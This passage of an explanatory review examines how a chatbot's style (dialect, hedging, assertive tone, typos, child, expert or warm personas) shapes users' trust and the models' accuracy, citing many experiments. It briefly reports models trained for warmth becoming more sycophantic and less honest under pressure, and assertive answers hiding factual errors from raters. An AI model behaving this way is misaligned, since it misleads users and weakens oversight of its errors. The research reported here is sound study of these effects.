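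The imitation may also have been poor. One suggestion about the colour of a watch began "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be…". In African American English, "be" in this position normally describes something habitual. In their screening questions, the researchers themselves translate "what homey be doin" as what a friend is usually doing. A watch's colour isn't habitual, so a fluent speaker could well have heard a mistake. The people who checked the phrases came from all backgrounds and judged which dialect each phrase sounded like, so a phrase could pass because it sounded like African American English to people who don't speak it.

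The translations into African American English also changed how confident the agent sounded. "I'm fairly certain" became "kinda certain", and "I'm somewhat confident" became "I'm kinda sure". The Queer slang versions kept the original expressions of confidence word for word. People who accepted fewer suggestions from the dialect agent may have been responding partly to the less confident wording, which would be sensible in any dialect.

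Speakers of Queer slang made some of the same complaints. One said, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", and another said, "there's a time and a place to use it". But the researchers labelled 32% of this group's comments as expressing positive emotions about the slang agent, compared with 4% of the comments about the agent that used African American English. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Basoah and colleagues point out that many people learn African American English at home as children, while most people pick up Queer slang later in life. People may feel more strongly about an imitation of the way their family talks.

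If that explanation is right, youth slang such as "ur" and "lol" might only slightly reduce trust in a chatbot among people who use the slang themselves, because they too learn it mostly from friends. No comparable experiment seems to have tested youth slang in language models yet. Such an experiment would need to include older readers, who could react quite differently to slang they don't use.

### Why a dialect says little about accuracy

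Neither agent ever gave an answer, so participants could not have penalised the dialect agent for being wrong. Those who thought it less intelligent must have relied on what they already associated with the dialect, or on flaws in the agent's imitation of it.

A dialect has its own grammatical rules. Someone who uses "be" for habitual actions is following a rule that standard English lacks, and this takes as much skill as following any other. But listeners often hear a dialect as a failed attempt at the standard language, so its speakers might seem poorly educated or careless. People mostly learn a dialect from their family and neighbours, which means it reflects where and with whom they grew up, not whether they did a task correctly. A listener who judges them less competent because of it is applying a belief about the group that speaks that way.

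Speakers of a dialect can hold such beliefs about it too. In early matched-guise experiments, French-speaking listeners in Montreal also tended to rate the French recordings below the English ones. All the participants in Basoah's experiment spoke the sociolect they were judging, but that doesn't make the judgement more accurate when some of them called it improper.

Even where dialect correlates with schooling, it is a poor guide to what an individual knows, since many people use it with friends and switch to standard English at work, and their knowledge doesn't change when they switch. Dialect can still sometimes carry information. If the people in some town who use more dialect have had less schooling on average, a stranger who knew nothing else about them might expect slightly worse answers to questions about chemistry.

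The objection is even weaker for a chatbot, which has no schooling or neighbourhood that its dialect could reveal. It writes that way because someone's prompt or script told it to. In Basoah's experiment, each suggestion in the sociolect was translated from one in standard English, so a participant who inferred less knowledge from "fa sho" than from "of course" was judging knowledge by how a suggestion had been translated.

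A developer could avoid the penalty by making every persona write standard English, and most speakers of African American English in this experiment would have been content with that. But 30% of them preferred the agent that used their dialect, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Letting users choose would serve both groups better than guessing a user's dialect from their name or messages.

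## Fluent, long and assured answers as signs of expertise

Readers may take a smooth, long, technical or assured answer from a chatbot as a sign of expertise. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research suggesting that coherent language and a confident tone can create an illusion of competence. But language models can easily write a confident paragraph that is wrong.

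### Long words

Many people think long words make them look clever. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

In the first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English. Some read the original and others read a version Oppenheimer had altered. He made the "highly complex" version by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and the "moderately complex" version by replacing every third one. Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, and Oppenheimer combined the two into a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged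 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

A thesaurus often suggests a word that doesn't quite fit, so the students may have objected to misused words instead of long ones. Oppenheimer therefore gave each of 39 other students one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. When they knew who the author was, they rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 after the simpler translation and 5.6 after the more complex one. When they didn't know, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. In a third experiment, 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation's abstract, and they rated its author as more intelligent when Oppenheimer had used the thesaurus to replace the long words with shorter ones (4.80 against 4.26).

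Oppenheimer attributes this to fluency, meaning how easily a reader can process a text. Two further experiments changed only the legibility of the text. In one, an awkward italic font lowered the author's perceived intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. But in the other, low printer toner raised it from 4.0 to 5.0. He thinks readers of the faint copies could see why the text was hard to read and overcorrected for the difficulty.

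The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The published statistics for the first four experiments correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. Together, the four experiments are more convincing than any one alone, because all four found an effect in the same direction. The toner result is significant, but it comes from only 27 students.

Oppenheimer also limits his conclusion to needless complexity. Experts may read jargon easily and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider, and a long word is sometimes the most precise one. Using "myocardial infarction" may therefore help a persona that writes for cardiologists, but using "utilise" instead of "use" probably doesn't help any persona.

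Other studies suggest that long or formal words can work in a writer's favour. In a pilot study reported in *Expectation States* (Nath, 2007), people associated textbook words with competence more than the words they would use with a friend. *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people used word length to distinguish doctors' advice from lay people's. The doctors presumably chose long words because they needed them, so this finding doesn't contradict Oppenheimer.

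Bower and colleagues studied specific detail as a sign of expertise. They had 100 people describe pictures and answer trivia questions on the same subjects. Another 160 people then compared pairs of descriptions and judged which writer knew more. When they saw one description from each writer, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Judges who knew little about a subject gave credit for specific statements whether they were true or false, while judges who knew the subject marked writers down for false details. One writer identified the person in a photograph as Stephen King and added that he wrote *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. To someone who doesn't know that, the added claim looks like extra knowledge. A language model can supply plausible details about almost anything, so its mistakes could impress people most in the subjects they know least.

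### "Powerless" language

The anthropologist William O'Barr studied more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges ("I think", "might") and hesitations than judges and expert witnesses did. Researchers came to call this style "powerless" language, and usually count tag questions, such as "isn't it?", as part of it.

Experiments have generally found that powerless language, such as hedges and hesitations, hurts a speaker's credibility. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers in a simulated trial seemed the most authoritative when they used few of either. The style of the testimony also affected how guilty people thought the defendant was. Areni and Sparks found in *Language power and persuasion* that powerless language influenced people's attitudes to an imaginary electronics product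 both on video and in print, so such effects don't depend on hearing a voice.

The bad impression can last. Johnson and Vinson (1990) found in a simulated budget hearing that witnesses who began with hedges and hesitations could not repair it by speaking powerfully later. Tobi's manner soon stopped mattering in the investment experiment, but its users could see whether its advice had made money, whereas an audience at a hearing has little except the testimony to judge by.

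Many experiments combine several markers of powerlessness, so they can't show which one causes the harm. Hosman and Siltanen (2011), in *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, varied hedges and tag questions separately, along with the quality of the argument. They report that tag questions and argument quality directly affected opinions of the speaker, but mention no such effect for hedges.

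In a more recent experiment, reported in *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, hedges did make speakers seem less knowledgeable, whatever their level of authority. Boosters, words meant to strengthen a claim, did not make them seem more knowledgeable. If this holds for chatbots, a developer could make a persona seem more knowledgeable by removing hedges such as "I think", but not by adding boosters such as "definitely".

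Hedges probably matter for chatbots, even though chatbots don't usually say "um" and have no position in a courtroom. A reader can take "I think" as a statement about what the writer knows, not only as a sign of low status.

### Longer explanations from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of length and hedging using answers from real language models. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

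The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, a probability calculated from the model's output and normally hidden from users. They measured how often each gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while estimates by people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach the reader.

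In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models present the same answers in nine ways. Each version began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long versions typically had 115 words, the short ones 34 and those without an explanation 9.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Trusting an answer more when it comes with reasons can be sensible, since a person who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to give any, but these models could write reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones.

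People also overestimated how accurate the models were. That finding may not apply widely, because the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. This choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, since the researchers rotated the styles across the same questions.

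In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found a similar pattern in behaviour. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses that gave sources or had inconsistent explanations. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly.

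### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

A confident tone could also stop people from noticing mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third asked for simple language, as if to a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

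The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Paid raters checked 1,500 responses for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves to estimate how many responses actually contained factual errors.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
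|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the model had no instruction about tone, raters reported about a fifth as many faulty responses as the researchers found. They reported about a tenth as many when the tone was assertive, and more than half as many when it was cautious. Raters thought the cautious responses had the most errors, but the researchers found the fewest there. Complex language made little difference to the number of errors raters reported, so technical vocabulary doesn't seem to hide mistakes as well as assertiveness does.

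Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of responses in which the model refused to answer from 3.5% to 24%. The figures in the table leave out refusals, but the remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The sample was also small. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked roughly 50 to 60 responses of each kind and found factual errors in 14 assertive responses and 6 cautious ones. They acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. These limitations less easily explain the raters' low counts, and programmers also miss errors in well-written ChatGPT answers.

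Another part of the study suggests why raters miss errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with the wrong request. Raters then reported more factual errors in it, although its facts had not changed and raters had been told to judge them regardless of the request. Their general impression of the response may have influenced their search for mistakes. An assertive tone could similarly lead raters to miss errors by making a good first impression.

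Assertive responses also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Since developers use people's preferences to train models, they may be teaching the models to sound sure of themselves. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary, because the models they compared differ in more than their training on preferences.

### What "I'm not sure, but" does for users

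The wording of a hedge can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 decisions per phrase. The weakest phrases also hedged twice, with "not sure" and "maybe".

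Relying less on an AI's answer helps only if the answer is wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's hedges improve people's own answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most participants also saw responses attributed to a fictional "AI system A" but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The responses were right on four questions and wrong on four.

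One group saw the responses without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the responses, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group got no AI responses.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
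| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use and depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy by nearly nine points. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but that conclusion is less certain because the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy.

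First-person hedges also made people less willing to depend on the system, but general hedges did not. First-person hedges hardly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was (3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person ones). That score combines ability with goodwill and integrity, so perceived competence could have dropped even though the overall score barely changed.

Hedging lowered trust and improved accuracy. But more scepticism was bound to help in this experiment, at least if people looked things up, because the AI was wrong half the time and people who had only the internet did better than any group that saw its responses. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

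The hedges seem to have helped people even on questions without one. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

Random hedges might not help users of a more accurate system. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If a system were right on 90 questions out of 100 and these effects stayed the same, hedging every answer would make people lose about 2.7 correct answers on the questions it got right and gain about 0.8 on those it got wrong. This calculation ignores any general increase in caution, and the accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis.

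Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues examined this by reanalyzing their second experiment, keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people in these experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

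The two experiments' results are consistent if people treat a hedge as a cue to look elsewhere. Participants in Kim's experiment could search the internet, while those in Steyvers's were supposed to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response. A user with no time or means to check may learn from a hedge only that the answer might be wrong.

More detailed warnings don't necessarily work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how uncertain a model is. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. A single indication for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Showing the uncertainty of the relationships described in an answer also lowered this confidence, but it led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they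 treated the display as a check already done for them.

### Hedges that report doubt and hedges that are a habit

A persona may write "I'm not sure" because the model's internal confidence is low, or because it has been instructed to sound modest. In the second case, it may write the phrase just as often when the model is almost certain. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a similar habit in some doctors, who soften the news by saying a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally can be misled.

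Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time. The first hedges on 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 20, and 8 of those are right. Its hedged answers are therefore 40% likely to be right, and its unhedged answers 90%. The second hedges on half its answers regardless of its internal confidence, so its answers are 80% likely to be right with or without a hedge. Users should check the first chatbot's hedged answers carefully and ignore the second one's hedges, but a single message from either could look the same.

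Kim's participants had no way to tell that the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged when it had trouble answering, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that it hedged to seem more human or avoid liability. Three thought someone had programmed it to express uncertainty, and one of them imagined a certainty score that triggered a message when it fell too low.

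A model told to hedge can also give false reasons for doubt. In one of Steyvers's questions, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both then have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers who know little physics might mistake this objection for an expert's caution.

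Users could work out which kind of hedge a chatbot uses by checking many of its answers and comparing how often the hedged and unhedged ones are right. Few people are likely to do that for a chatbot they consult to save time.

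## Whether style says anything about a model's reliability

Readers may have good reason to distrust a message full of typos. Someone who rushed an email may also have rushed the calculation in it, and someone who rereads a message before sending it has a second chance to notice a wrong number. If careless writing and careless thinking go together, a typo is a reason to check the rest of the message.

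Many typos have causes other than ignorance of the subject. People who know their subject well may still make typos because they have dyslexia, a small phone keyboard or little practice in the language, and a spell checker can remove every typo from a bad argument. A typo is evidence of a wrong answer only to the extent that typos are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, which is what diagnosticity measures.

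### What one typo is worth

In an invented example, a person answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. Typos appear in 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a typo | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Answers without a typo | 720 | 140 | 84% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the cue's diagnosticity, gives the same results. The odds start at 4:1. A typo lowers them to 4:3, and clean text raises them to about 5.1:1.

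A typo therefore lowers the chance that an answer is right by 23 points, but clean text raises it by only four, because 70% of the wrong answers have no typos either. Most chatbots rarely misspell words, so their users mostly see clean text, which is the weaker evidence.

Now suppose a chatbot also gets 80% of its answers right, but its developer has used the system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the conversation starts) to have it make occasional typos so that it sounds friendly. It makes typos in 14% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Of its 140 answers with typos, 112 are right, which is still 80%. A reader who applies the rule that worked for the person will think these answers have a 57% chance of being right, which is 23 percentage points too low. Checking the person's 140 answers with typos would uncover 60 mistakes, but checking the chatbot's 140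 would uncover only 28 of its 200 mistakes, as many as the reader could expect to find by checking 140 of its answers at random.

This example assumes that the instruction affects only spelling. Language models learn from human writing, in which careless spelling may often accompany careless reasoning, so telling a model to write carelessly might also make it reason carelessly. No published experiment seems to have tested this with typos or slang, but researchers have measured the accuracy of models told to act as children or experts, and of models trained to sound warm.

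### Models that play children

A childish role made some early chatbots perform worse. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested models told to answer as if they were 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20 years old. In one test, a small open model called Vicuna-13B had ten rounds to learn which of two options paid more. It earned more as the age it was assigned rose to 20. Between 20 and 60, the assigned age made no significant difference.

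In another test, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car without naming them, and an image-recognition system tried to match photographs to the descriptions. The system got about 4% right when ChatGPT played a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it played a 20-year-old. As a 2-year-old, ChatGPT had described different cars in much the same words. The role evidently kept it from using knowledge it had.

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 simulate 1,296 children aged one to six. The simulated children answered questions about false beliefs, such as where someone will look for an object that has been moved without their knowledge. As the stated age rose, the answers were more often correct and their language was more complex. A reader who saw only these answers could reasonably have taken simple language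 as a sign that an answer was more likely to be wrong.

Newer models don't necessarily perform worse when told to act like a child. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave models a reading test that Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. They told each model to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. Someone who expected GPT-5.4 to read only as well as a real child would have underestimated its score by about 29 points. Because the models only chose answers, the experiment shows that the role had little effect on accuracy but doesn't show how childish their writing would have sounded.

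Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by limiting how many statements from the text a model could retain before it answered. Withholding information worked better than telling a model to act as if it didn't have it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "competence paradox": a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its expertise still affects how it plays a novice.

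A more detailed role may work better. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil's profile listed what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep, for example about subtraction. The researchers analysed 130 conversations in which the model departed from the profile at least once. In two of the three lessons, most lapses showed knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had (66.9% and 55.4%). In the third, 36.5% did.

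Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. In the subtraction lesson, it departed from the profile again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. More capable models generally kept to the profile better. In Balog and Bakken's experiment, however, the more capable models scored even further above the children.

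The difference in instructions could explain this conflict. A capable model can follow an instruction to keep a particular misconception about subtraction, but the description "a typical 10-11 year old" doesn't specify which questions to get wrong. The choice of situations may also have exaggerated the advantage of newer models, because Xu and colleagues used only situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. More reasoning didn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 departed from the profile slightly more often in conversations when the researchers set it to reason at length.

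A simulated pupil's spelling mistakes are a poor guide to what the model knows. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) asked models to write essays that would earn particular scores for qualities such as content, organisation and grammar. They compared essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with real school essays that had received the same low scores.

| | Real weak essays | Claude's imitations |
|---|---|---|
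| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 |
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 |

Claude made about 19 times as many capitalisation errors as the real students and wrote much simpler sentences. It had been instructed to write badly, so these errors aren't evidence that it can't capitalise correctly. But the instruction also asked for weaker content, and according to an automatic essay scorer, Claude and GPT-5.4 matched the requested quality more closely in content than in organisation and language. A persona prompted this way could therefore give worse answers as well as misspell words.

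Sometimes a model's style is also better than its role calls for. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating learners who talk through a problem were more coherent and wordier than real learners. A model playing a beginner may sound more competent than a real one, and in this case the impression is correct.

### Models that play experts

Many people begin a prompt with "You are an expert in" some subject, hoping for better answers. Salewski and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B did best on multiple-choice exams when they told it to be an expert in the subject. They compared this with other roles, such as "average student", but not with a prompt that gave no role, so some of the difference could have come from the student roles making the model worse.

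*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared nine open models with and without an expert role on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But when Gemma-2-27B was given the role of a narrow specialist, it did worse than with no role in 22% of tasks and better in only half as many.

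The researchers also gave the models personas with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points across the range. A user who expected an "uneducated" persona to know as little as a person with no schooling would greatly underestimate it.

Irrelevant details sometimes affected accuracy more. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the usual effect because it is the worst result among twelve names or six colours. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, and readers have no good way to guess which names do the most harm.

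In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. But long descriptions raised the scores that another language model gave to written answers in five of eight categories, including science and technology. Hu and colleagues explain that the science role added no knowledge but gave the answers a structure that the judging model scored higher.

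Human readers may prefer the same structure. If so, an expert persona could seem more competent while being slightly less accurate, and its style would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy. But the result depends on the model. Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and every expert role improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the expert's subject. The researchers think the extra text in the prompt may have led these models to reason more.

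The length of the roles may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found more harm than Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who used roles of a single sentence. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026, but their results still make it hard to claim that a persona that sounds like a specialist is generally more accurate.

### Models trained to sound warm

Training could have deeper effects than prompting because it changes the model itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this by training models to be warm, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published the final version as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

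The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people to sound warmer, such as by adding empathy, validation and more informal language, without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, the largest being GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test, except that the smallest did worse on MMLU. They had apparently lost little of their general ability.

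Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This suggests that warmth, rather than training in general, caused the extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model in its system prompt to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

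Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment also needed a comparison with models trained on the original replies. They made this comparison with three small models and 15,870 conversations. The table shows the average of each model's published accuracy scores on the trivia, misconception and medical tests that both teams used.

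| | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

All three models got worse even when they were trained on the original replies. Training on warm replies instead made two of them slightly worse still but harmed the third less. Most of the damage in this experiment came from training on these conversations at all.

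This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their training did more general harm. For example, the small DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% when it learned from the original replies. Damage that large could hide a modest effect of warmth. Neither team trained larger models on the original replies, which would be necessary to settle the question.

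Shi and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests more closely. With this set, warm training left Llama's scores on the three knowledge tests unchanged. But all three models scored lower on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. Warm training may therefore leave a model's knowledge intact but make it less likely to give the right answer, which would fit the finding that warmth did more harm when users stated false beliefs.

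Warm prompts had no consistent effect in Shi and colleagues' tests. Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. It raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. A user who notices that a chatbot sounds warm can't tell which of these effects to expect, or whether the warmth comes from a prompt or from training.

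### What a user can infer

Most of these experiments compared whole personas, not individual answers. A chatbot that sounds warm, childish or scholarly probably does so whether its answers are right or wrong, so users can't tell from its manner which answers to check. At most, its manner could help them choose between chatbots. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and training it to be warm has the average effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, the warm version will be right about 73% of the time. Even this comparison only works between two versions of the same model, because a warm model from 2026 may well be more accurate than a cold one from 2023.

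To identify doubtful answers, a user needs a cue that varies with accuracy from one answer to the next. Hedges can provide such a cue if the model uses them when its internal confidence is low. An unprompted misspelling might also be informative, because it could indicate a weak or malfunctioning model, but there is little evidence about this. Typos and slang that a system prompt adds are probably uninformative if the prompt changes nothing else.

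A childish persona is a reason for more caution if its instructions describe what it shouldn't know. If the instructions only specify an age and a way of talking, the persona may be nearly as accurate as the same model without it. An expert persona justifies hardly any extra confidence. A warm style is a weak reason for caution, mainly when the user has just stated a belief that could be wrong.

Users usually can't see the system prompt, but if the service allows it, they can ask the same model the same question in a new conversation without the persona. If the answers differ in substance, the persona may have affected more than the style, although a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Agreement between the answers doesn't show that they are right.

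It is harder to learn from experience whether a cue is informative. In the invented example, a user who checked 100 of the person's answers would find about 14 with typos, of which 8 would be right. If typos were uninformative, about 11 would be right. Chance alone can easily change such a count by two, so the user might still be unsure after checking 100 answers.

A developer can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, with and without the persona. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on the habits of chatbots, recommends testing changes to a persona together with factual accuracy in the subject people will use it for. If the developer published the results, users wouldn't have to guess the chatbot's reliability from its style.

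## Effects on reliance and on the checking of AI work

If an AI's writing style changes which answers a user accepts, rejects or checks, it can change how many mistakes the user makes, even if the content of the answers stays the same.

Researchers can express the two possible mistakes, over-reliance and under-reliance, as rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

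Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Here is how three invented users would do:

| User | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of answers, whatever their quality | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| Accepts 70% of answers, whatever their quality | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If a sloppier style turned the first user into the second, it would prevent 5 mistakes and cause 20. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference in harm could easily be that large for a dose of medicine, but probably not for a film recommendation. The third user does better than both because they can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. A style that only raises or lowers trust in general doesn't give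 users that ability.

Most people have some ability to spot wrong answers themselves, which makes the trade-off between helping on wrong answers and hurting on right ones less one-sided. In Kim's medical experiment, first-person hedges placed at random still helped more than they hurt, probably because participants already doubted some of the wrong answers.

Users can avoid this trade-off by checking doubtful answers against a reliable source, which takes some time but lets them reject only the wrong ones. So it matters whether style affects how often users check answers, and whether they check the ones that are wrong.

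### Warmth and the habit of checking

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured both kinds of mistake and tracked checking. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot answered either a tigress from Champawat, which was right, or the *Anopheles* mosquito, which was wrong.

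Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers had the model rewrite the neutral answers in the warm style, so both versions should have contained the same facts. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

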